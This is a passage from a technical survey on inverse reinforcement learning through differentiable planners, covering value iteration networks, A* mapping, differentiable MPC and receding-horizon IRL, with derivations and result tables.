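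A value iteration network (VIN) uses a convolutional network to turn an image of the surroundings into a reward map. After the last sweep of value iteration, a final layer converts the $Q$-values of the agent's own cell into action probabilities. Training raises the probability of the expert's action. It also adjusts the value iteration filters, so the network learns the effects of moves along with the reward. Tamar and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, requires known transitions. They aimed to learn a policy that can plan, and the reward map is a by-product.

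"Value Iteration Networks" trained its networks on grids with random obstacles, with an optimal policy as the demonstrator, and tested them on new grids. A run succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. The table compares the VIN with two networks that choose actions without planning.

| Grid | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
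| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grid, the fully convolutional network mispredicted fewer single moves than the VIN (9% against 11%) but failed far more often. The VIN's errors were mostly on moves that mattered little. Sharing weights between sweeps also helped. With only a fifth of the training data, success on 16×16 grids was 98.2% with shared weights and 91.9% when each sweep had its own.

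In a harder test, the input was an overhead photograph of Mars, and any ground with a slope of ten degrees or more counted as an obstacle. The VIN learned about the obstacles from paths alone, without elevation data, and succeeded 84.8% of the time. A planner that used an obstacle detector trained on the true slopes reached 90.3%, only 5.5 points higher.

### Why the gradient is the same as matching visits

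Suppose the planner uses the soft maximum of the MaxEnt model and runs until its values stop changing. Training on the probability of the expert's actions then gives the same gradient as Deep MaxEnt, provided that actions have certain outcomes. Without discounting, the log-probability of one demonstrated action is

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

When we add this up along the demonstration, every value between the start and the goal appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The goal has a value of zero, so the sum is

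$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = R(\tau) - V(s_0) = R(\tau) - \log Z.$$

This is the MaxEnt log-likelihood, and its derivative with respect to the reward of a state is demonstrated visits minus expected visits.

Backpropagation computes the expected visits without separate code. The derivative of the soft maximum $V(s)$ with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is $\pi(a \mid s)$. The backward pass therefore begins at the starting state with a weight of 1, divides that weight among the next states according to the policy, and repeats this at every step. Wulfmeier and colleagues do the same calculations in the forward sweep that finds the expected visits. In the earlier example with two roads, differentiating the log-probability of the first action gives $0.8 - 0.269 = 0.531$ for the first road, as before.

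Discounting breaks the cancellation because the value of the next state is multiplied by $\gamma$. Gleave and Toyer restore it by multiplying the log-probability of the action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. An ordinary classification loss weights all steps equally, so its gradient is slightly different. Random outcomes also break the cancellation. The visit formula is then only approximate, but backpropagation still gives the exact gradient for the recorded actions.

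Backpropagating through a planner can take a lot of memory. A planner that runs one sweep per cell on a 64×64 map with four moves produces about 67 million $Q$-values, and the backward pass normally needs all of them. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) avoids storing them all by using only the converged values. These values satisfy a fixed-point equation, and differentiating it gives a linear equation that a second iteration can solve. For soft value iteration, this linear equation is the one for expected visits.

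### Where the two methods differ

Most differentiable planners don't meet the conditions for this equivalence. A VIN runs a fixed number of sweeps, and information about the goal travels only one cell per sweep. If the goal is 30 cells away and the network runs 20 sweeps, the goal cannot affect the agent's first move. More sweeps would help in principle, but each one adds a layer, and gradients shrink as they are backpropagated through many layers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the original VIN, run with up to 600 sweeps, never solved a 35×35 maze that needed more than 60 steps.

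Their version computes the filters from the map, so a move into a wall can have a different effect from a move across open floor. It also forces each filter's weights to sum to one, and trains some of the intermediate sweeps directly on the expert's action. With 5,000 sweeps, it solved 100×100 mazes that needed up to 1,800 steps. The original VIN succeeded in well under 40% of mazes of that size.

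Planners also differ in the transitions they learn. The original VIN uses the same filters in every cell, so it cannot represent a wall as blocking a move and can only give it a low reward. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states it failed to score every possible move above every collision. Their planner, CALVIN, predicts which actions are available in each cell and reduced this figure to 1.6%. On new 15×15 mazes, CALVIN reached the target 99.0% of the time, against 75.6% for the VIN. On photographs from real buildings that were not in the training data, its advantage was within the variation between runs (47.6% against 45.0%).

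A VIN also takes a hard maximum, so the gradient in each cell passes only through the best action. A route slightly worse than the best gets no gradient, even though a small change in reward could make it the best. With a soft maximum, every route contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability.

### Building the map and planning with A*

*Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, by Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, exploits a practical advantage of hard maximisation. Their robot moves through an unknown place towards a goal. For each laser point, a program uses camera images to compute scores for classes such as road, sidewalk or building.

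For every cell and class $k$, the map stores the log-odds $h^k$, the logarithm of the probability of class $k$ divided by the probability that the cell is free. Bayes' rule then turns new evidence into addition:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \sum_{\text{points}} (g - h_0),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting value and $g$ is the log-odds that a single laser point implies. A trainable matrix computes $g$ from the point's class scores and from the distance between the cell and the end of the laser beam. Cells behind the point where the beam stopped don't change. If "free" and "wall" are the only classes, two points that each add 1 raise the probability of a wall from 50% to 88%. A fully convolutional network then turns the log-odds into costs. Every step is differentiable, so the training error also adjusts the map-building matrix.

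The planner is A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. It starts at the goal and works backwards until it knows the exact cost of reaching the goal after each of the robot's possible moves. If $Q(x,u)$ is this cost for move $u$ in state $x$, the model of the expert is

$$\pi(u \mid x) \propto \exp\big(-Q(x,u)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how often the expert deviates from the best move.

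$Q(x,u)$ is the sum of the costs along the cheapest path that begins with $u$, so raising the cost of one step on that path by a small amount raises $Q$ by the same amount. Raising a cost elsewhere changes nothing. During the search, A* records which cell follows each explored cell, and tracing these links gives the whole gradient without storing any value-iteration sweeps. Let $\mu_u$ be 1 for the steps on the cheapest path that begins with $u$ and 0 for all others. If the expert chose $u^*$, then

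$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(u^* \mid x)}{\partial c} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mu_{u^*} - \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\,\mu_u\Big).$$

This resembles demonstrated minus expected visits, but $\mu_{u^*}$ describes the planner's best continuation after the expert's move, which may differ from where the expert went next. Suppose the expert turns right, and the best path costs 10 to the right and 9 to the left. With $\alpha = 1$, the model turns right with probability 0.269. Training lowers the costs along the right-hand path and raises those along the left-hand path, each with a weight of 0.731. The changes cancel where the two paths merge near the goal.

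This is the action-by-action model compared with MaxEnt earlier. On an empty grid, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov found that the two models gave very different values but similar differences in value between the moves in each cell, so both gave good paths.

They compared their system with Deep MaxEnt on artificial grids of empty floor, wall, lava and lawn, where the robot could see only three cells ahead. They trained on 10,000 maps and tested on new ones. The larger test, in the CARLA driving simulator, used 300 expert trajectories from three towns and a 256×256 grid. In the table, "correct moves" was measured on validation maps and "goals reached" on separate test maps.

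| World and method | Correct moves | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 grid, Deep MaxEnt | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| 16×16 grid, mapping and A* | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| 64×64 grid, Deep MaxEnt | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| 64×64 grid, mapping and A* | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Driving, Deep MaxEnt | 85.3% | 89% |
| Driving, Deep MaxEnt with class counts | 82.6% | 87% |
| Driving, mapping and A* | 94.2% | 93% |

The modified Hausdorff distance to the expert's path fell from 2.305 to 1.097 on the 64×64 grid and from 4.331 to 2.538 in the driving test. Choosing one move on the 64×64 grid took 3.1 ms, compared with 19.7 ms for Deep MaxEnt, which plans over the whole map.

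These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show that its gradient is better than Deep MaxEnt's. The Deep MaxEnt baseline had no map that accumulated observations over time, and on the artificial grids its input was the number of laser points in each cell, which does little to distinguish lava from lawn. The grid demonstrations also came from a shortest-path program, which suits a model built on shortest paths. In the driving test, adding class counts made Deep MaxEnt worse, probably through overfitting. The simulated streets had no other vehicles or pedestrians.

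### Rewards that compensate for the planner

The main objection to learning rewards this way is that the reward can compensate for the planner's errors, because training adjusts it until the built-in planner reproduces the expert's moves. Suppose the goal is ten cells away and the planner runs only five sweeps. Training can still produce the right first move by placing a reward halfway. An exact planner given the same map might step on and off the halfway cell forever, collecting its reward each time.

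Tamar and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Their filters could not represent walls, but they remark that the network still planned successfully "by appropriately shaping the reward". This correction is harmless, since a penalty on wall cells does not affect the routes of a planner that treats walls as impassable. But the final layer of a VIN can also learn to favor actions with low $Q$-values, so the reward map could have the wrong sign even when the policy is correct.

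Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether such rewards work outside the planner they were learned through. They simulated demonstrators on 14×14 grids in which seven cells had nonzero rewards. They inferred the rewards by backpropagating through a planner, gave them to an optimal planner, and measured how much of the maximum true reward that planner earned. They also measured how well the inferred rewards and the original planner predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. The first and last columns below are for an optimal demonstrator, and the middle one is for a demonstrator who chooses moves at random, with better moves more likely.

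| Planner used for inference | Reward earned | Reward earned, noisy demonstrator | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value iteration | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |
| VIN, first trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| VIN, first trained to imitate an optimal agent | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| VIN, trained from scratch together with the rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

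The VIN trained from scratch predicted moves best, but its rewards were almost useless to another planner. They contained enough information to predict behaviour, in a form that only this VIN could use. Good predictions on new maps are therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, yet most studies of differentiable planners on maps report only prediction results or success rates.

Training the VIN on a sensible planning task first removed most of the problem but still left it about ten points below exact planning. The VIN's limit of ten sweeps probably explains part of this gap. But exact planning did much worse with the noisy demonstrator, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve types of demonstrator, against 89.5% for the VIN that had seen known rewards. An exact planner can also distort the reward if its assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong. All of these demonstrators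 were simulated, so the size of the effect for human data is unknown.

The A* system is less exposed to this objection than a VIN, because its search is exact and its transitions are fixed in advance. Some newer systems bring the problem back through their loss. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) learns off-road cost maps from satellite images and aerial laser scans through Neural A*, a differentiable version of A*. Its loss compares the expert's path with every cell the search explored, including those not on the final path. If the search explores 300 cells to find a 50-cell path that matches the expert's, training still raises the cost of the other 250, even if the ground there is just as good. This makes the search faster, but the learned costs then partly reflect how the search works.

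*Trailblazer* trained on 4,000 simulated trajectories and then on public GPS tracks. It served as the long-range planner in field trials in North Carolina, alongside a separate short-range planner. The paper reports no intervention counts or comparisons with other cost maps, so the trials provide little evidence about the quality of the costs. *SuReNav* (2026), which learns when a robot may cross areas it should normally avoid, likewise penalises such areas if the search explored them but the human demonstrator did not.

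One remedy is to build known features of the behaviour into the planner, so that the cost map doesn't have to imitate them. *DAA* (2025) does this for smoothness. People often draw paths that are neither the shortest nor the smoothest, so the method learns, along with the rest of the network, how strongly A* should favour gentle turns. Another remedy is to train without the planner. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a driving system, learns costs only for positions the car can reach, and trains them to rank the expert's behaviour, collisions and departures from the road in the right order. This keeps a planner's errors out of the learned costs, but engineers must decide which outcomes count as bad.

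More varied demonstrations could also help. A VIN's learned filters act as a transition model that differs from the real one, and Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of transitions may have the wrong optimal policies under another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that a reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. The method first cycles through the available environments, then collects demonstrations in those that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed in their experiments.

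## Learning costs through model-predictive control

Grid planners choose among a few moves per cell, which suits a robot crossing a map. A racing car or a robot arm has continuous positions, speeds and forces, and engineers often steer such machines with model-predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller solves

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(x_t,u_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t),\quad u_{\min}\le u_t\le u_{\max},$$

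where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control, $c$ the cost and $f$ a model of how the machine moves. The controller carries out only $u_1$ and then solves the problem again from the state it has reached. The number of steps $T$ is its horizon. A car that plans 25 steps ahead can brake for a bend that a car planning five steps ahead has not yet taken into account.

Engineers usually tune $c$ by hand. Learning it from an expert's controls instead requires knowing how the controller's plan would change if the cost changed slightly.

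### The gradient of a one-step controller

The smallest possible controller plans one step. Its action $u$ moves the state from $x$ to $x+u$, and its cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q(x+u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p\,u^2,$$

where the weight $q$ penalises ending up away from zero and the weight $p$ penalises effort. At the minimum, the derivative $q(x+u)+pu$ is zero, so $u=-qx/(q+p)$. With $x=q=p=1$ the controller picks $-0.5$. Suppose the expert picked $-0.8$. Half the squared error is then 0.045, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is 0.3.

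One way to get the gradient is to unroll the optimiser, which means backpropagating through every calculation it made. If the optimiser is gradient descent from $u=0$ with a step size of 0.25, it steps to $-0.25$, $-0.375$, $-0.4375$ and so on towards $-0.5$. As with value iteration on grids, backpropagation has to store all of these steps.

The alternative is to differentiate the optimality condition. The equation $q(x+u)+pu=0$ must still hold after a small change in $q$, so

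$$(x+u)+(q+p)\frac{\partial u}{\partial q}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial q}=-\frac{0.5}{2}=-0.25.$$

Multiplying by 0.3 gives a gradient of $-0.075$ for $q$. The gradient for $p$ is $+0.075$, so training raises $q$ and lowers $p$. These gradients don't depend on how the optimiser found $u$.

Training ends when $q/(q+p)=0.8$, which means $q=4p$. Small gradient steps on both weights end near $q=1.37$ and $p=0.34$ when starting from $q=p=1$, and near $q=13.7$ and $p=3.43$ when starting from $q=p=10$. These two controllers act identically in every state, so the demonstrations determine only the ratio of the weights. Fixing one weight makes the solution unique.

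### Differentiable MPC

Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, extended the second approach to full controllers with many steps and nonlinear dynamics. They use the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the algorithm that also trains the controller in guided cost learning:

1. Guess a sequence of controls and predict the trajectory that follows from it.
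2. Around this trajectory, approximate $f$ by a linear model and $c$ by a quadratic one, and solve the simpler problem with a version of LQR that respects the control limits.
3. Repeat step 2 around the new trajectory until the trajectory stops changing.
4. Compute the derivative of the imitation error with respect to every state and control on the final trajectory.
5. Solve one more LQR problem with the last approximations. It starts from a state of zero, drops the constant terms of the dynamics, and has the derivatives from step 4 in place of the linear cost terms.

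Write $\tau_t$ for the state and control at step $t$ together, and let the approximate cost be $\frac12\tau_t^\top C_t\tau_t + c_t^\top\tau_t$. If $d_t$ is the solution of the extra LQR problem, the gradients of the imitation error $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_t}=d_t,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_t}=\tfrac12\big(d_t\tau_t^\top+\tau_t d_t^\top\big).$$

The chain rule then gives gradients for the parameters that determine $C_t$ and $c_t$, whether these parameters are a short list of weights or the weights of a neural network.

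For the one-step controller, the extra problem is to minimise $\frac12 q d^2+\frac12 p d^2+0.3d$, which gives $d=-0.15$. Multiplying $d$ by the state the controller reached, $x+u=0.5$, gives a gradient of $-0.075$ for $q$, as before. Multiplying $d$ by the action, $-0.5$, gives $+0.075$ for $p$.

The backward pass requires one LQR solve, regardless of how many iterations the forward pass took, and can reuse matrix factorisations from the forward pass. Amos and colleagues found this much faster than unrolling the solver, especially when it needed many iterations.

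They tested the method on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart, with another MPC controller as the expert. The cost was a weighted distance to a goal state, with both the weights and the goal learned. Learning both at once was unstable, so they alternated between them every ten epochs. In nearly every case, the learned controller imitated the expert much better than a recurrent neural network trained on the same data, and it often recovered the true cost.

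Training can still get stuck. In a simpler test, the learner knew the expert's quadratic cost and had to infer linear dynamics from the expert's behaviour. It found the true dynamics in half of the trials and converged to wrong ones in the rest. Although each planning problem has a single best solution, the imitation error can have several local minima as a function of the learned parameters.

The learned cost and dynamics model can also compensate for each other's errors. Amos and colleagues gave the expert's pendulum damping and a wind-like force that the learner's model could not represent. A model fitted to recorded motion predicted the next state slightly better, but one fitted to the expert's actions gave better imitation. A cost learned through a wrong model can similarly shift to match the expert's actions.

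A recent test on a larger system went better. In *TurboMPC*, Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a differentiable solver for graphics processors that was up to 58 times as fast as Amos and colleagues' code. They used it to recover the cost of an MPC controller that keeps a simulated humanoid robot standing. The learner had 100 demonstrations and started from 20 random sets of weights, ranging from 0.5 to 12. After 1,000 training steps, the median distance between the learned and true weights was 0.59, and 19 of the 20 runs came within 1.0.

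*TurboMPC* reports 18 weights in its main text, but according to its appendix, training learns only 12, one for each dimension of the state, and the control weights stay fixed at 0.001. Fixing them sets the overall scale of the cost, which the demonstrations do not determine. The learner also had the expert's motion model and a cost of the right form, so the test shows that the optimisation works but provides little evidence about the costs behind human behaviour.

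### When the gradient is wrong or missing

The optimality conditions hold only at an optimum, so the extra LQR solve usually returns a wrong gradient if the solver stops early or the trajectory never settles. Amos and colleagues say that solvers often fail to converge when a neural network models the dynamics. In the one-step example, if gradient descent stops after one step, at $u=-0.25$, backpropagating through that step gives $-0.1375$, the correct gradient for a controller that stops there. The optimality formula gives $-0.206$. Unrolling is the better choice in such cases, even though it takes more computation.

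Limits on the controls cause a different problem. Suppose the action may not go below $-0.4$. With $q=p=1$, the controller would pick $-0.5$ without the limit, but it stops at $-0.4$. A small change in $q$ no longer changes the action, so the extra LQR solve sets $d$ to zero for every control at its limit. If the expert picked $-0.2$, the error is 0.2 but the gradient is zero, and training cannot correct $q$. If the expert is also at the limit, every $q$ above $\frac23 p$ fits perfectly, so the demonstration gives only a lower bound on $q$ relative to $p$.

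The gradient jumps at the point where a limit starts to bind. For $p=1$, $\partial u/\partial q$ goes from $-0.36$ to 0 as $q$ passes $\frac23$. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) smooths these jumps with a log barrier, an added cost of $-\kappa\log(\text{distance to the limit})$ that keeps the solution slightly away from the limit. With $\kappa=0.01$, the one-step controller's action is $-0.363$. When the expert's action is $-0.2$, the gradient for $q$ is now $+0.011$, which is small but lowers $q$ as it should.

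In their own example, a point with limited acceleration moves along a line to track an unreachable target. Gradient descent on a tracking weight stalled when the limits were hard or only weakly smoothed. With enough smoothing, it reached the best weight of 1.10 from starting weights of both 0.1 and 10. However, the smoothed controller solves a slightly different problem and stays slightly inside its permitted range.

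### Costs for a controller that plans from images

*Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) applies the unrolling approach to a real robot arm. A detector reduces each camera image to four keypoints, most of which follow the object in the gripper, and a small network predicts how they move when the joints turn. The cost is a weighted sum of the squared distances between the keypoints and their positions in a goal image. Training adjusts only these weights. The simplest version has one weight for each keypoint and image axis, eight in all. A second version has a separate set for every time step, and a third blends a few sets smoothly over time.

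The planner starts from no movement and takes a gradient step on the joint movements $u$:

$$u_{\text{new}}=u-\eta\,\nabla_u C_\psi,$$

where $\psi$ are the weights. Das and colleagues predict the keypoints under $u_{\text{new}}$, measure their squared distance from the demonstrated keypoints, and backpropagate through the planning step to $\psi$. The demonstration can therefore be a video without any record of joint movements.

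On a simple reaching task, costs learned from one demonstration did about as well as costs learned from ten. The object moved only sideways in those demonstrations, and the learned weights were small for the vertical axis and for a keypoint fixed in the background. The harder task was to put a bottle on a shelf after learning from a single human video. The table gives the mean squared distance of the keypoints from the goal when the robot started near the human's starting position and when it started closer to the shelf.

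| Cost | Start near the human's | Start closer to the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no learning | 26.96 | 15.76 |
| Learned weights, constant over time | 40.99 | 3.61 |
| Learned weights for each time step | 6.12 | 3.53 |
| Learned weights blended over time | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The human moved the bottle sideways and then down. The time-dependent costs put more weight on horizontal distance in the first half and on vertical distance in the second, which constant weights cannot do. The robot needed more than the video, so Das and colleagues also trained its motion model on data from controllers that already roughly achieved the task.

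The learned weights also depend on the step size $\eta$. In the one-step example, a single gradient step of size 0.25 from $u=0$ gives $u=-0.25q$ for any $p$, so copying the expert's $-0.8$ requires $q=3.2$. With a step of 0.5, it requires $q=1.6$. If $p=1$, an exact planner would pick $-0.76$ with the first weight and $-0.62$ with the second. Das and colleagues consider this scaling an advantage because it fits the costs to the planner that will use them. Their baseline, Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, produced weights with a similar pattern but much smaller values, and the arm performed far worse with them. Retuning the step size would have improved the baseline, so some of the gap comes from the scale of the weights, not from errors in inferring the task.

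### Networks that set a short-horizon controller's cost

A long planning horizon makes the cost easy to write but slows planning. *ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) trains a short-horizon MPC controller to copy a long-horizon one with a hand-tuned cost, which serves as the demonstrator. A neural network takes the state of a racing car and the curvature of the track over the long horizon, and outputs corrections to the coefficients of the short-horizon controller's quadratic cost at each planned step. Training compares the first few steps of the two plans and backpropagates the error through Amos and colleagues' solver to the network.

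The next table shows lap times in seconds on the training track and two new tracks. It covers horizons of 5 and 25 steps for the simple car model, which ignores tyre slip, and 12 and 45 steps for the tyre model.

| Car model and track | Long horizon | Short horizon, hand-set cost | Short horizon, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, training track | 8.29 | 9.09 | 8.39 |
| Simple, new track 1 | 6.27 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
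| Simple, new track 2 | 8.79 | 9.54 | 8.82 |
| Tyres, training track | 9.89 | 20.36 | 12.82 |
| Tyres, new track 1 | 8.72 | 15.12 | 12.00 |
| Tyres, new track 2 | 10.25 | 17.74 | 15.12 |

With the tyre model, the learned controller performed well below its teacher but needed 77% less computing time per step. The new tracks had no bends sharper than those in training, so they tested the controller on new sequences of familiar bends.

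The learned cost on sideways position is positive in right-hand bends and negative in left-hand ones, and it closely follows the curvature ahead. It gives the short-horizon controller information about a bend beyond its horizon, and doesn't mean that the teacher prefers one side of the road. The one-step example shows the same effect. An expert with $q=p=1$ who plans two steps ahead picks $-0.6$ from $x=1$. A one-step controller can copy this only with $q=1.5p$. A two-step controller given these weights overreacts and picks $-0.68$. This kind of compensation was a fault on grids but is the purpose here, although such a cost is useful only with the horizon it was trained for.

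Rickenbach and colleagues also report that training is sensitive to starting states from which no plan satisfies the limits. With the tyre model, the error had poor local minima, so they saved the version with the best lap time.

*VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach et al., 2026) replaces exact knowledge of the track with images from a camera on the car. A recurrent network, which can retain information about parts of the track that have left the picture, sets the cost of a six-step controller from noisy, partly hidden track measurements. It learns from a teacher that plans 25 steps with perfect knowledge but always keeps a backup plan that stays inside the camera's field of view. In simulation, the learned controller lapped in 7.44 s, compared with 7.91 s for the same controller with a fixed cost and 7.39 s for a 25-step controller working from the same images. It took 32 ms per step, while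 the 25-step controller took 545 ms. On two unseen tracks, its lap times were within 0.03 s of the teacher's.

The network's inputs and memory mattered more here than the form of the cost. On 100 courses with many wide obstacles, a version of ZipMPC extended to handle obstacles never finished a lap. Using a teacher that respects the field of view raised the completion rate to 4%. Marking which inputs were real measurements and processing each image's measurements in sequence raised it to 46%, and adding memory across images raised it to 94%. Trisovic and colleagues trained everything in simulation and then ran it on a small real car, which still needed an external motion-capture system to supply its speed. Obstacles could stand only at the sides of the track.

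### Sampling around the controller

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid differentiating the controller. Their cost for a state, $g_\theta(x)$, is a shallow neural network. The cost of the controls is a fixed quadratic. At each time step, the method samples many control sequences of length $K$ around the current plan, runs them in a simulator and gives sample $j$ the weight

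$$w_j\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac1\lambda S_\theta(V_j)-\sum_{k}u_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}v_{j,k}\Big).$$

Here $S_\theta(V_j)$ is the total state cost along the sample, $u_k$ the planned control, $v_{j,k}$ the sampled one, $\Sigma$ the noise covariance and $\lambda$ a constant. The network is then updated with the same kind of gradient step as in guided cost learning, but this step compares the samples only with the expert's next $K$ steps. The weighted average of the samples becomes the new plan, as in the MPPI controller. The system carries out the first control and moves to the next time step.

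The method needs only the states in the demonstrations, not the expert's controls, but the simulator must be able to restart from any state along a trajectory.

Xu and colleagues compared it with f-IRL, which adjusts a reward until the policy visits the same states as the expert, and with GAIL and AIRL. They added random noise to the controls, including the expert's. The table gives the learned policy's return as a fraction of the expert's at the same noise level.

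| Task | Noise | Receding horizon IRL | f-IRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Hopper | High | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Walker | None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Walker | High | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Ant | None | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Ant | High | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Car racing from images | None | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Car racing from images | High | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

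The method matches f-IRL on the three walking robots without noise and outperforms it under noise, which the method's cost function models explicitly. Scores given as fractions of the expert's return can mislead at high noise, because the expert also gets much worse. Noise cut the ant expert's return from 5,759 to 253, so even 91% of that return means poor walking. AIRL scored 0.17 on the noise-free ant, although it had come close to the expert on Fu and colleagues' ant task, so the baseline results may depend heavily on the set-up.

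In a re-optimisation test, Xu and colleagues learned a cost without noise and trained a new policy on it under high noise. Relative to the noise-free expert, the new policy scored 0.69 on Walker, compared with 0.22 for f-IRL, and 0.67 on Hopper, compared with 0.62. The test changes how reliably the system carries out commands, but not the robot's body or the type of optimiser. They warn that planning over short windows may tie the learned cost to the optimiser, and leave testing this to future work.

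On Hopper, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, learning with a window of 5 steps was fast but stopped improving at a return of about 1,100. Windows of 20 and 100 steps both ended above 3,000, but the window of 100 needed more than ten times as much simulation as the window of 20. Xu and colleagues prove that small errors in each window add up to a total that grows at most linearly with the length of the task, whereas the errors of behaviour cloning can grow quadratically. The bound is $T\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, where $T$ is the length of the whole task and $\epsilon$ limits the KL divergence between the expert's controls and the planner's in each window. The bounded distance can never exceed 1, so for 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about $2\times10^{-6}$.

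### What a planner's structure buys and what it rules out

These methods differ in how much of the cost they learn:

| Method | What training sets | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues | Weights and a goal state | MPC controller |
| Das and colleagues | Weights on keypoint distances | Scripted robot motion or human video |
| Bravo-Palacios and colleagues, humanoid | Weights on state errors | MPC controller |
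| Rickenbach and colleagues | Network that outputs quadratic cost coefficients | Longer-horizon MPC |
| Trisovic and colleagues | Recurrent network that outputs such coefficients | Longer-horizon MPC |
| Xu and colleagues | Network that scores each state directly | Trained policies |

Only Xu and colleagues learn a neural cost as in guided cost learning, where the network can assign any value to any state. In *ZipMPC* and *VIGOR-MPC*, the network adapts the cost to the situation, but the cost within each plan is still quadratic. Several other systems also put a network in front of an MPC controller, but they train it on a reward that engineers wrote and infer nothing from demonstrations. These include *CA-AC-MPC* (2026), the point-mass test in *TurboMPC*, and the racing controller of Zhang, Schwan and colleagues.

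The planner already has a model of how the machine moves, so less has to be learned from data. Eight weights can realistically be learned from one demonstration, while a network that maps images to joint movements would have little chance with so little data. The clearest evidence that the planner helps comes from a baseline in *ZipMPC*, a network that copies the long-horizon controller's actions directly. With horizons of 5 and 25 steps, the network's error over the first five steps was 0.086, not far above the 0.068 of the learned cost, but it never completed a lap. A controller with a learned cost replans at every step under the laws of motion and the track limits, so a small error in the cost is less likely to send the car off the road.

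The protection that constraints provide depends on the accuracy of the motion model, and many solvers weaken it. *ZipMPC* handles limits on the state through penalties, and *TurboMPC* offers slack variables, which let a plan break a limit in exchange for a penalty, because an unsolvable problem would halt training. Solving an optimisation problem for every action also takes time. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) notes that even a solver that handles large batches on a graphics processor needs more computation than a small neural network.

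The same structure limits what the learner can represent. The one-step controller always moves the state towards zero and never past it, so no positive weights can reproduce an expert who picks $-1.2$ from $x=1$. They also can't reproduce an expert who ignores small errors and corrects large ones sharply, because the controller's action is always the same fraction of the error. Context-dependent weights remove the second restriction, because the network can raise $q$ when the error is large.

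Learning a cost is harder when demonstrators solve a task in several ways. If some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a controller that returns a single plan and trains on squared error is drawn towards the middle, as a single-Gaussian policy is. Limits in the planner may keep it off the obstacle, but then it copies the demonstrators on one side and treats the others' driving as error. The sampling method trains on a probability distribution over control sequences, so it can give both routes a low cost, although its controller still averages the samples into one plan.

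## Overfitting: reward networks that recognise the demonstrations instead of the task

A cost function with eight weights cannot overfit much because it can represent so little. A reward network with thousands or millions of weights, however, can fit the demonstrations almost perfectly without learning anything about the task.

Sampled and adversarial methods train the reward network to separate the demonstrations from the robot's own runs, so the network can use any difference between the two sets to lower its training loss. Suppose a person records the demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. Let $m$ be 1 in every morning image and 0 in every afternoon image. A discriminator with log-odds of $10(m-\frac12)$ then assigns the correct label a probability of 99.3% on every image. But the robot cannot change the time of day, so the log-odds it receives as reward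 are −5 whatever it does, which gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

A reward network can also recognise the demonstrations by the camera angle or by the hand of a person guiding the robot arm. If there are only a few demonstrations, it can memorise exactly where the objects stood in each.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* why the problem grows during training. At first the robot moves clumsily, and the discriminator can tell its attempts from the demonstrations by either the movements or the irrelevant details. As the robot comes to move like the expert, only the irrelevant details still tell the two apart. The reward therefore becomes less informative as the policy gets better. Image generators suffer less from this because they control every pixel of their output, whereas a robot doesn't control the lighting or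 the starting positions of objects.

### Camera images and video games

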